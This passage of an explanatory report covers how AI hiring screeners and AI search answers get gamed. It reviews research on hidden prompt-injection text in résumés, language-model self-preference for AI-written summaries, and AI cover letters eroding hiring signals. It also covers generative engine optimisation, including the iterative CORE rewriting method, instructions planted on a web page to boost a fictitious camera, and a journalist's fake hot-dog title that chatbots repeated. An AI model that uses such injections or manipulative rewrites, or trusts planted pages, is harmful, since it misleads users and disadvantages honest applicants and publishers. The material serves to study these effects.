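| 1 | 100% | 22% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 9 | 33% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | – |

The first user gets most of the benefit and does little harm to each of the others. Once three people use the trick, honest candidates have no chance. As more people use it, they compete mainly with each other, and their advantage over the original 30% disappears. But a candidate who doesn't use the trick still has no chance, even when it has almost stopped helping those who do.

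The experiments suggest that the outcome may be less harsh. When eight out of ten candidates used the sentence, hardly any of those eight moved up, though more than half would have if it had kept working perfectly. DeepSeek-V3.2 therefore seems to have given the sentence less weight once most résumés contained it. That would spare the remaining honest candidates some of the loss, but Baxi and colleagues did not measure what happened to them.

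Real applicants are still at the early stage of using hidden text. If 1% of résumés contain it, a pool of 300 includes about three such résumés, which can push at most three people off the shortlist. Most of those résumés would contain planted skills, which the experiments did not test. The experiments also used synthetic résumés and measured quality only by years of experience. The models read each résumé directly, whereas a real system might discard the added sentence when it sorts the text into fields.

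### When the screener prefers AI writing

An applicant can also benefit from self-preference without hiding anything. Self-preference is a language model's tendency to score its own text above equivalent text from people or other models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang measured it using 2,245 real résumés that people wrote before AI writing tools became common.

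The researchers changed only the summary at the top of each résumé, where applicants describe themselves in a few sentences. They removed the original and had a language model write a new one from the rest of the résumé. The new summary had to be about as long as a typical human one. A model then saw both summaries in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger one.

A model might choose its own summary because it is clearer. The researchers therefore statistically controlled for differences between the two summaries in each pair, including length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The larger models still had a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. Two smaller models had biases of 28% and about 12%, and the smallest had none.

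GPT-4o's bias of 82% is the difference between its chance of choosing its own summary and its chance of choosing the human one. If the two summaries were equal on the measured features, it would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9% of the time.

Those features don't measure everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to compare summaries. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the original. This is better evidence of bias than the statistical adjustment alone, although only three people judged each type of comparison.

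Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice each, once with the human summary and once with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model chose four of these ten résumés. An unbiased model would have chosen two of each kind on average. Depending on the occupation, the AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely than the human versions to make the shortlist. Taken as a ratio, that means they filled about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. The advantage was largest in business occupations like sales and accounting, and smallest in fields like agriculture and car repair.

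The simulation isolates the effect of writing style by making every candidate compete against an equally qualified copy. In a real pool, differences in experience would often outweigh the style of a summary. Style would matter more among nearly equal candidates, especially since Castleman and colleagues found that models do not reliably decline to choose between equally qualified people.

### Gaining without meaning to

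Suppose an applicant asks a chatbot to tidy up her summary and check it for mistakes, and the facts stay the same. If the employer screens with the same model, her score may rise because the model scores its own phrasing higher. Her merit has not changed, so by the neutral definition she has gamed the evaluator, although she only wanted help with her writing. Another applicant who wrote an equally good summary herself may lose her place as a result.

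Xu and colleagues also tested this kind of use by asking models to improve the wording of the original summaries without changing the experience or qualifications described. Most models still preferred their revised versions to the originals, though generally less strongly than when they had written the whole summary.

An applicant can benefit in this way without technical skill, but she does need to use AI, and perhaps to be lucky in her choice of model. It is less clear how much the choice matters. When models compared their own summaries with those of another model, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over LLaMA's, after adjustment for quality. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA showed little preference. Measured against human judgements of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant bias towards its own writing over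 another model's.

The large bias against human summaries may reflect a taste for AI writing in general rather than each model's preference for its own writing. The main experiment cannot separate the two, because each model compared human summaries only with its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated them by reanalysing an earlier study in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, research papers and films. On average, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than the general popularity of each model's writing would predict, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

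By contrast, all five models preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The study did not involve hiring, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The paper discloses that Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question. Later research that the paper reviews is mixed. One 2026 study tested 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine were biased against it.

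If models generally score AI writing higher than human writing, an applicant gains most of the advantage by using any capable model, and applicants who write for themselves lose out. If each model mainly favors its own writing, applicants who use AI can also lose out by choosing a different model from the employer's. The evidence so far better fits a general preference for AI writing, though some models also appear to give their own writing a smaller boost.

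Xu and colleagues tested two ways for employers to reduce the bias. One was to tell the screening model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The other was to let two small models vote alongside the main one.

| Screening model | Original bias | Bias after the instruction | Bias after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
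| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The instruction costs almost nothing, but it left a large bias in two of the three models. Voting left less bias. However, the two small models can outvote the large one, and even a panel that chose at random would have no bias. An employer would therefore need to check that the panel still recognised good candidates before relying on it.

### What newer models do

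The closest replication on newer models is *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, November 2026). Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 pairings of a real CV with a real job advertisement. Nine of those models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

Self-preference was small and varied by model. When the models were given both the CV and the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash favored its own letters most, scoring applications that included them 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no self-preference. For comparison, stronger candidates scored about 2.25 points higher than weaker ones when the models were given only their CVs.

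The models also scored letters similarly to some extent, regardless of who had written them. They gave the highest scores to letters whose content closely matched the job advertisement. When the models were also given the CV, they still rewarded this match, but the choice of writing model mattered much less. The most popular writer's average advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12, so an employer can reduce the effect of an applicant's choice of AI tool by giving the screener the CV as well as the letter.

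Small differences can still decide who makes the shortlist. Pagan and colleagues ranked 50 candidates for each job by CV, then added letters to see how many of the top 25 would lose their places. When everyone's letter came from the same model, about two did. The worst combination, in which all the stronger candidates used a small Llama model and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, displaced a further 1.8 strong candidates on average. Real applicants would not divide so neatly by tool, so the usual effect should be smaller.

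The two models that did worst as writers were small ones that people can run for free on a laptop. Pagan and colleagues conclude that applicants who cannot pay for AI will be at a disadvantage. This is plausible but probably overstated, since many of these applicants can use the free version of a commercial chatbot.

The study suggests that the choice of AI tool makes only a modest difference with newer models. It included no letters written by people, so it did not test whether those models still prefer AI writing to human writing. Pagan and colleagues expect applicants who don't use AI to face a larger disadvantage, but their evidence comes from earlier studies, including the one by Xu and colleagues.

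## What happens when AI makes a polished application cheap for everyone

Employers used to be able to infer from a cover letter written for a particular job that the applicant had at least made the effort to write it. A language model can now produce such a letter in seconds. In most research on this change, only the applicants use AI, and human employers evaluate them. Who loses therefore depends largely on how employers respond when they can no longer trust what they read.

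### Spence's signalling model

In Spence's 1973 model, a task that takes effort can reveal ability even if the task itself is useless. Economists have mostly applied the model to education, but it works equally well for application letters.

Suppose half the applicants for a short job are able and would do work worth £200, and the other half would do work worth £100. Employers cannot tell the two groups apart, and competition makes employers pay what they expect an applicant's work to be worth. Applicants earn points by tailoring a letter to the job. Each point takes effort worth £4 for an able applicant and £11 for a less able one, because less able applicants understand the job less well.

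Employers pay £200 to anyone whose letter has at least 10 points and £100 to everyone else. An able applicant spends £40 to gain £100. A less able one would have to spend £110 for the same gain, so she doesn't bother. Only able applicants write good letters, as the employers believed, so a good letter is a signal of merit.

If AI halved everyone's cost per point, to £2 for able applicants and £5.50 for less able ones, employers could ask for 19 points. Less able applicants would again stay out, and able ones would spend £38, about as much as before. The harm comes when AI helps less able applicants more than able ones. Suppose a point now costs £2 for an able applicant and £3 for a less able one. If employers still ask for 10 points, everyone sends a good letter, and employers learn nothing from it and pay everyone the average of £150. Employers would have to ask for 34 points to separate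 the groups again.

| Situation | Points required | Able applicant's pay minus effort | Less able applicant's pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | £160 | £100 |
| AI, same standard | 10 | £130 | £120 |
| AI, higher standard | 34 | £132 | £100 |

Able applicants lose about £30 whether or not employers raise the standard. Employers lose nothing in this example, because they pay able applicants less when they cannot tell them from the rest. If AI made tailoring free for everyone, no standard would separate able applicants from the others.

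### What a tailored proposal was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off digital jobs. Each applicant submits a short written proposal and a bid, the price she wants for the job. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. The study covers 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

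To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model compare each proposal with the job advertisement and answer nine questions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four concerned general quality, including clear English and evidence of relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, but a proposal got no points for them if it was almost identical to another by the same person. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

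Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting her bid by about $26, when the average bid was $149. The signal also seemed to work as Spence described. Workers took about 90 seconds on average to read the advertisement and apply, and the same worker scored higher when she took longer. Workers who took longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

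By spring 2024, a proposal scoring one standard deviation higher was worth only about $15 to employers. Proposals written with Freelancer.com's own AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and those that took longer to write tended to score lower. A high score no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well. Scores varied more than before, but employers cared less about the differences.

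### A simulated market with no written signal

Evidence that the signal weakened does not show who got hired instead, and language models may also have changed the jobs on offer or workers' productivity. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers learned nothing from applicants' writing. Employers in the simulation see only bids and facts such as an applicant's country and reputation on the site.

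| Outcome | Change when the signal disappears |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the top fifth of workers by ability | 19% less often |
| Hiring of the bottom fifth of workers by ability | 14% more often |
| Average wages | Down 5% |
| Worker surplus (workers' gains after their costs) | Down 4% |
| Employer surplus (the value employers get beyond what they pay) | Up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | Down 1% |

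Without proposals to go by, employers choose more by price. Galdin and Silbert estimate that more able workers tend to have higher costs of doing a job, perhaps because they have better uses for their time, so they often cannot match the lowest bids. Able workers with the highest costs lose most and are hired 24% less often. Employers hire weaker workers but pay them less, and the two effects nearly cancel out, so the loss falls on able applicants, as in the example with letters.

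These figures come from a simulation that removes the signal entirely, not from what happened on Freelancer.com, where a better proposal was still worth something in 2024. Employers in the simulation also cannot respond by interviewing more people or setting a test. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from workers' bids and the time they spent applying, assuming that more able workers find it easier to produce a good proposal. A skilled programmer who put little effort into proposals could count as less able. The results are best read as an estimate of what could be lost if written applications become worthless and nothing replaces them.

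### How employers on the site responded

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effects of the AI cover letter tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. With one click, the tool wrote a letter from the job description and the worker's profile. Only workers on plans costing about $9 a month or more could use it, and employers could not see who had. Using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the advertisement.

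Workers with access to the AI tool sent more closely tailored letters, and those who had previously written generic ones improved most. Over three quarters of the AI letters went out within a minute. After the tool launched, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) weakened by 52%.

The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some of the letters written without the tool may have come from ChatGPT, and GPT-4, released a month before the tool, may have contributed to the decline. Still, employers could not reliably tell who had done the work, so workers who tailored their own letters got less credit for it. They are the clearest losers in this study, because they had changed nothing. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by only about 5%,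 and Cui and colleagues do not consider that result robust.

Employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs and reviews instead. The link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. Employers with hiring experience on the site discounted tailored letters more than newer employers did.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed, although their data end in September 2023. The stable wages suggest that, at least by then, the market had not been harmed as much as in the simulation. But employers could have filled the same share of jobs with different people, so these results don't rule out that more able workers lost jobs to less able ones.

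### Experiments with known experts and real recruiters

Neither employers on Freelancer.com nor researchers learn how good the rejected applicants were. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, avoided this problem by recruiting 343 people whose backgrounds they knew. Each person wrote job applications or business pitches in one field they had worked in and one they had not, first alone and then with the option of using ChatGPT. About 800 evaluators with experience of hiring or investing in those fields, who knew which texts ChatGPT had helped to write, then estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

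When writers used ChatGPT, their texts looked better but were more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. The size of the effect depends on the measure, and the simplest measure, average squared error, barely changed. The evaluators allowed for the polish, giving the average writer a 45% chance of being an expert with or without ChatGPT, but they became worse at telling which writers were experts. They were also willing to pay 6% to 9% more for other evidence, such as a background check, so some of the cost would fall on employers.

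Among writers from countries where English is not the main language, however, ChatGPT improved the experts' texts more than the non-experts', and by one measure the evaluators became more accurate. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know a field's technical terms can guide a chatbot and spot its mistakes even if their English is imperfect. This fits their model, in which AI can make a signal more informative if it helps experts sufficiently more than non-experts.

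*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to ordinary graduate recruitment. In it, 137 students at two Dutch universities had an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. Only some could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the chosen company marked each letter without knowing that the experiment involved AI.

ChatGPT raised the letters' average mark by 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used it. ChatGPT improved the opening and closing paragraphs, while the recruiters' interest depended mainly on the letter's clarity and the student's account of why she wanted the job. It removed over a third of the language errors but added longer words that made the text harder to read. When the researchers asked ChatGPT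 to mark the letters, it gave higher scores to the ones it had helped to write, so these students might have done better with an AI screener.

The students used GPT-3.5, and current models probably describe someone's motivation more convincingly. The sample was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect on interviews.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each marked five of the letters. Those asked to identify the ones written with ChatGPT were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Recruiters who knew which letters were unaided gave the best of those letters higher marks, and were more likely to invite their writers to interview, than recruiters who knew only that some applicants had used ChatGPT. A good writer who writes without ChatGPT therefore loses credit she would get if she could prove it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues modeled the resulting mismatches between graduates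 and companies and estimated an efficiency loss of up to 0.8%.

### When better writing helps employers choose

The main evidence on the other side is *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025), a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. The researchers gave some of them software that suggested corrections to their résumés, and those jobseekers were hired 8% more often, at 10% higher wages. The researchers found no evidence that employers were disappointed with the people they hired, as they should have been if the software had merely disguised weak workers as strong ones.

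Wiles and colleagues explain this with a model in which good writing makes ability easier to see but is not itself a signal of ability. A programmer who describes her past projects in confusing English may be excellent, but an employer with 60 applications will not stop to work that out. Correcting her sentences gives the employer more information.

The software did not generate text, so jobseekers had to supply the content. As Abbas Nejad and colleagues point out, the experiment also took place in 2021, when employers had no reason to suspect that a machine had written a résumé. The résumés averaged about 70 words, and many had errors worth correcting because only a fifth of the jobseekers came from English-speaking countries. A chatbot that writes a whole letter for a fluent graduate helps an employer much less.

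Some of the extra hires may also have taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to jobseekers without the software. The advantage would probably shrink if everyone had the same help, as it would with hidden instructions in résumés.

### Was good prose ever merit?

Writing well is part of a copywriter's job, but for a programmer or an accountant it is mostly a proxy for skill, and one that favours people who grew up speaking the employer's language or whose parents could correct their letters. Emma Wiles, then publishing as Emma van Inwegen, told Blumberg for an MIT Sloan article that if two workers have identical skills, the one with the better-written résumé is more likely to get the job. If so, fluent writers were taking jobs from equally good or better workers long before ChatGPT, and AI could help such workers get some of those jobs.

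Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued high scores on the tailoring questions but showed no clear willingness to pay for high scores on general quality, which included the standard of English. They seem to have cared whether an applicant had thought about their particular job, which takes effort in any language. By making polished writing available to everyone, AI removes an advantage that often had little to do with merit. But when it also imitates signs of thought about the job, employers lose information they had good reason to use.

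Cui and colleagues identified the "weaker writers" who gain most from AI by how they had written letters, without measuring how well they did the work. This group probably included both people less suitable for the job and good workers who wrote poor letters. AI also does not always help most where language is the obstacle. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, ChatGPT improved writing less, on average, for people from non-English-speaking countries than for people from English-speaking ones.

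### Newcomers without a track record

If employers trust letters less and work histories more, people without a work history are likely to lose. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that employers on Freelancer.com valued a reputation one standard deviation better as much as a bid about $28 lower before ChatGPT and $46 lower by spring 2024, while the value of a better proposal fell. Newcomers have no reviews until someone hires them, even if they can write a good proposal on their first day.

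Some of this change may also have come from busy employers relying more on the site's ranking, which is based largely on reputation, as the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Neither Galdin and Silbert nor Cui and colleagues report how much newcomers' chances of getting hired changed. In the simulation, hiring rates changed far less between groups with different visible characteristics, such as reputation, than between more and less able workers.

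Track records may also be a poor replacement for the signal that applications used to give. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible facts explain only about 3% of the variation in workers' ability. An employer who relies on them could shut out many newcomers and still learn little about who is best. The problem could be worse for school-leavers and graduates, who often have no reviews or past employers. Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest, which would let newcomers prove themselves but take employers time and money.

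### Selling AI help to both sides of the contest

Companies that sell writing assistance also affect how much applicants must spend to stand out. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a seller that sets its price and how much its tool helps stronger and weaker applicants. Applicants can show their ability through written work, which AI can help with, or through evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. Employers have limited capacity for this harder-to-fake evidence.

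The earlier example shows how the seller can profit from helping less able applicants. After AI arrived, a point of tailoring cost an able applicant £2 and a less able one £3, so employers had to ask for 34 points. Suppose £1 of each cost is the seller's fee and the rest is the applicant's effort checking and editing. The seller then improves the tool for less able applicants, which lowers their cost to £2.50 a point. They could now reach 34 points for only £85, so employers must raise the standard to 41 points to keep them out.

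The less able applicants still buy nothing. Able applicants now spend £82 instead of £68, and the seller collects £41 from each of them instead of £34. They keep paying because employers would otherwise treat them as less able and pay them £100. This leaves able applicants with £118 instead of the £160 they had before AI. A study that measured only accuracy would miss this loss, because employers still sort everyone correctly. Vaccari proves that total welfare can fall in this way, even though employers can still fully see applicants' ability and AI makes each piece of writing cheaper to produce.

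Competition does not necessarily solve the problem. If several companies sell the same existing tool, they charge only what it costs to run, and employers can tell applicants apart. But applicants may then put more resources into standing out than they would if a single company sold the tool at a higher price.

Employers that add a few more work trials to verify ability could also end up knowing less about who is able. When stronger applicants can prove themselves partly through trials, they need less AI writing, so the seller earns less from them. It may then make more money by helping weaker applicants produce the same application as stronger ones. This happens only under some conditions. If employers have the capacity to run enough trials, the trials alone deter imitation, and stronger applicants no longer need AI to stand out. Vaccari's results are purely theoretical, and nobody has yet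 shown that real sellers design or price their tools this way.

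## Search rankings and AI answers

Website owners were gaming search engines long before jobseekers began gaming résumé screeners. A high ranking brings visitors, who bring sales or advertising income. A page's merit is how well it serves the person searching. When a weak page games its way to a high ranking, better pages lose visitors and searchers get a worse result.

### How a page reaches the searcher

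A search engine collects copies of web pages and stores them in an index. When someone searches, it finds the matching pages and ranks them. Its proxies for merit include how closely a page's words fit the search and how many other sites link to it. Google says in its spam policies that it generally assumes a page, even a new one, is about as good as the rest of its site.

A hypothetical search engine ranks pages by adding a score out of 10 for relevance to a score out of 10 for the site's reputation. A small site's careful review of air purifiers gets 9 for relevance and 3 for reputation, a total of 12. A thin page that an outside company has placed on a famous magazine's site gets 6 and 8, a total of 14. The thin page ranks higher, although it is less useful to the reader.

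An AI answer involves more stages, which Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, sets out in a survey of 45 studies. The system decides whether to search the web at all, retrieves some pages, orders them and passes the top few to a language model. The model then writes an answer and cites some of those pages. The chance of a citation is therefore the product of three chances:

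chance of a citation = chance that the system searches × chance that it then retrieves the page × chance that it cites the page once retrieved.

If these are 50%, 10% and 40%, the page appears in 2% of answers.

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is work intended to raise a site's pages in search rankings. It can also affect AI answers by making a system more likely to retrieve a page. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) targets the AI answer, usually by rewriting a page so that a model will make more use of it. In the example, a rewrite that raises the chance at the last step from 40% to 56% increases the share of answers citing the page from 2% to 2.8%. But if the new wording also cuts the chance of retrieval from 10% to 7%, that share falls to 1.96%, slightly lower than before the rewrite.

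Martinez reports that rewriting the body text of pages for AI made them about 9% less likely to appear among the first 20 retrieved in SAGEO Arena, a simulated search system with 171,003 documents. Final citations fell by about 6%.

### Work that helps readers and work that only moves the rank

Site owners improve a page when they correct an error or answer a question it had left out, but they game the search engine when they pay other sites to link to it. Google's policies prohibit bought links, lists of repeated keywords and mass-produced pages that offer readers little. They also prohibit buying a lapsed web address to exploit its reputation, for example to put casino content on a former elementary school's site. Another banned practice is hiding white text on a white background, which some job applicants now do in résumés. Walsh (2026) describes this as an SEO trick from 25 years ago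 in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

Much SEO falls between these cases. A shop may change "trainers" to "running shoes" in a page title because its customers search for "running shoes". The shoes and the page are no better, but people who want the shoes can now find them. The ranking may move closer to merit, just as practice with a test's format can bring a nervous student's score closer to their ability.

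### Who can afford SEO, and what ranked well

Good figures on SEO spending by firm size are hard to find, so the belief that large firms gain most rests largely on reasoning about costs. Many of those costs are fixed, so they are lower per visit for larger sites. A £5,000 overhaul costs 0.5p per visit for a site with a million visits a year, and 25p per visit for a site with 20,000. A large publisher can also apply what it learns from one site to all its others.

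HouseFresh, a small independent site that reviews household products, has accused the media group Dotdash Meredith of "swarming", in which several sites in one group publish on the same topic and push independent competitors down the search results. The two companies are competitors, and the accusation doesn't show what either of them spent.

The evidence on which pages rank well is better. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected the results every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*. On average, higher-ranked pages were more heavily optimised, showed signs of lower text quality and had more affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys something.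 The blog beSpacific quotes the researchers' finding that only a small portion of product reviews on the web used affiliate marketing, but most of those in the search results did.

Fortune (2024) reported that Google had better results than its two rivals and the most effective countermeasures, though spammers eventually found ways around them. Results tended to improve after an update and then get worse again.

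These findings fit the idea that gaming pushed better reviews down, but they do not prove it. Affiliate income can pay for honest testing, and pages may have ranked well for reasons other than optimisation. The comparison is also between pages and does not measure the size of the companies behind them. It covers search in 2022 and 2023, before Google changed its rules and AI summaries became common.

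### When anti-spam changes hit small publishers

In March 2024 Google released a core update, a broad change to how it ranks pages, and announced new spam rules. It told the news agency AFP that it wanted to show "fewer results that feel made for search engines" (Kuwait Times, 2024). HouseFresh, a small review site, then lost 91% of its Google traffic, according to Search Engine Land's *Small review site lost 91% of its Google traffic*. HouseFresh's managing editor, Gisele Navarro, said that Google was favouring "affiliate-focused SEO content" from big media brands. PPC Land puts the loss at 95%, measured from the Helpful Content Update, an earlier change in September 2023.

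Google defended the March update, telling AFP that it only launches changes its experiments have shown to improve results. But Danny Sullivan, who handled Google's relations with website owners, agreed that some of the small sites that lost traffic were "really good sites". He said in Search Engine Roundtable's *My Interview Of Google's Search Liaison On The August 2024 Core Update* that Google would keep adjusting its systems to reward them.

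In October 2024 Google invited 20 independent publishers to its headquarters, chosen from more than 13,000 submissions. Sullivan reportedly told them that many of the affected sites had "nothing wrong" with their content. Pandu Nayak, a senior Google executive, said he could not guarantee that the sites would recover, according to attendees quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google’s next algorithm update is coming soon*. Some attendees later complained to PPC Land that Google had not acted on their feedback. HouseFresh had regained traffic by October 2025, which Navarro attributed to "hard work and a lot of luck".

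Sullivan's reported remarks went against his employer's interest, so they are strong evidence that Google's changes produced false negatives. They do not show how many good sites lost traffic, or whether small sites lost it more often than large ones. A site's fall in the rankings after a core update also does not mean that Google judged it to be spam, since these updates reorder the results as a whole.

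Google also acted against pages that ranked well because of their host site's reputation, as the thin page on the magazine's site did. A policy it introduced in March 2024 allowed it to demote outside companies' pages that trusted sites hosted mainly to exploit the sites' ranking. According to The Next Web (2026), news publishers objected that the policy affected them disproportionately because they often earn money from affiliate partnerships. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into the policy under its rules for large digital platforms.

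Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced a compromise in August. Google no longer demotes such pages for users in the European Economic Area, but it may treat them as separate from the host site, so that they rank on their own merits. In the example, the thin page would keep its 6 points for relevance but might get only 2 for reputation, which would put it below the small site's review without a penalty.

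*Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, criticises the European intervention and defends the original policy. The change is about three months old, so its effect on searchers and small sites is still unclear. If Google fails to identify hosted pages reliably, its leniency will hurt small competitors. Under the old policy, publishers with legitimate commercial sections faced the main risk.

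### Does rewriting pages for AI help low-ranked sites?

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and ran the first large test of it. For each query, they had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations, using the text of the top five Google results. They measured a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words attributed to it, giving more weight to words near the beginning. They then rewrote one page in nine ways.

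Adding quotations worked best, raising average visibility from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, reduced visibility to 17.7%. The widely repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%" comes from this experiment. It refers to a page's share of an answer, not its number of visitors.

In another test, all five pages used the same method at once. The table shows how much visibility the first- and fifth-ranked pages gained or lost.

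| Method used by all five pages | First-ranked page | Fifth-ranked page |
|---|---|---|
| Adding citations | −30% | +115% |
| Adding quotations | −23% | +100% |
| Adding statistics | −21% | +98% |
| More authoritative tone | −6% | +6% |
| More fluent writing | −2% | +2% |

The lowest-ranked page gained most from the three methods that added evidence. Its percentage gains were large partly because it started low. If the top-ranked page began with 30% of the answer and the fifth-ranked page with 10%, adding citations would leave them almost level, at about 21% and 22%.

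Aggarwal and colleagues argue that GEO could therefore help small creators compete with large corporations. But they did not measure who owned the pages, and a page in fifth place may belong to a large company. The test also included only pages in Google's top five results, so it offers no evidence that GEO helps the many small sites that rank lower. And if Google had ranked the pages correctly, evening out their visibility would have given searchers more of the weaker sources.

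*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested similar methods more widely, using about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. The tasks were to recommend retail products, video games and books, and to answer questions about news, debates and general topics. The study measured how many places earlier a model cited a page after the page was rewritten.

Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none of the three involved answering questions. No method worked with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest gain was 0.36 places, for retail products, from adding a summary written for the model at the top of the page. Placing a retail page first in the text the model received raised it 2.77 places. That position depends on the search stage, so a site that already ranks well in search has an advantage that rewriting could not match.

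The two studies measured different things, which explains much of their disagreement. A page can fill more of an answer without the model citing it any earlier. The studies agree more closely on the effect of competition. In *C-SEO Bench*, the average gain shrank as more competing pages adopted a method, and approached zero when all of them did. Each owner would then have paid for a rewrite that left the order roughly unchanged.

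### Stronger methods and current chatbots

Those tests used models from 2024 or earlier and fairly simple rewrites. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published in November, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on current chatbots. They put pages for 80 fictional brands on the live web. Each brand had six versions of one product, with identical specifications and prices within 0.2% of a common base. The versions otherwise differed only in their descriptions and customer reviews, so one that ranked higher because of its text had no more merit than the others.

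One method, CORE, was far more successful than the rest. It repeatedly has a model rank the competing products, compares the result with the target ranking, and revises the text. The researchers also gave it feedback from ChatGPT's rankings before the final test. Any version would come first for 17% of brands by chance. The CORE version came first for 76% on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini.

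Claude was an exception. When Kong and colleagues gave it the text directly, it ranked the CORE version last on average and most often put the original first. CORE's success rate also depended on the order of the pages. On ChatGPT, it was 74% with the pages in one order and 94% with the order reversed.

The experiment gave the chatbots the pages' addresses, so it did not test whether they would have found the pages unaided. It still overturns any general conclusion from *C-SEO Bench* that rewriting hardly works. But a seller would need some technical skill and access to several models to use the most successful method, while adding a quotation takes minutes.

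The experiment also shows how easily GEO becomes deception. The methods rewrote customer reviews, and a real seller who did that would be attributing statements to customers who never made them. An automated check flagged all 80 descriptions produced by the "add statistics" method for numbers that the product specifications contradicted or did not support. True, relevant statistics improve a page, but a model that rewards statistics without checking them also rewards invented ones.

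### A hot-dog champion invented in 20 minutes

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a much cruder method could work. He wrote an article in 20 minutes and published it on his personal website, naming himself the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing a nonexistent championship. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries at the top of its search results) repeated the claim, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Claude did not repeat it.

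Germain chose a topic with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that it was easy to dominate because nobody was searching for it. The trick should be harder for "best laptop", where a planted page competes with thousands of others. It is more worrying for a small local trade or an obscure medical product, where a chatbot may find only a few pages. Martinez describes a more commercial test by Nestaas and colleagues, in which instructions planted on a web page raised an AI system's recommendation rate for a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%, which would have taken recommendations away from rival cameras.

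In May 2026 Google added attempts to manipulate AI responses to its definition of spam. Sites that use spam tactics to get into AI Overviews may now rank lower or disappear from results. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google told reporters that the change only clarified rules it already enforced. The rule helps only if Google can detect the planted pages, and there are no good public figures on how often it does. It is less clear what, if anything, OpenAI changed.

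### Which sites AI answers cite

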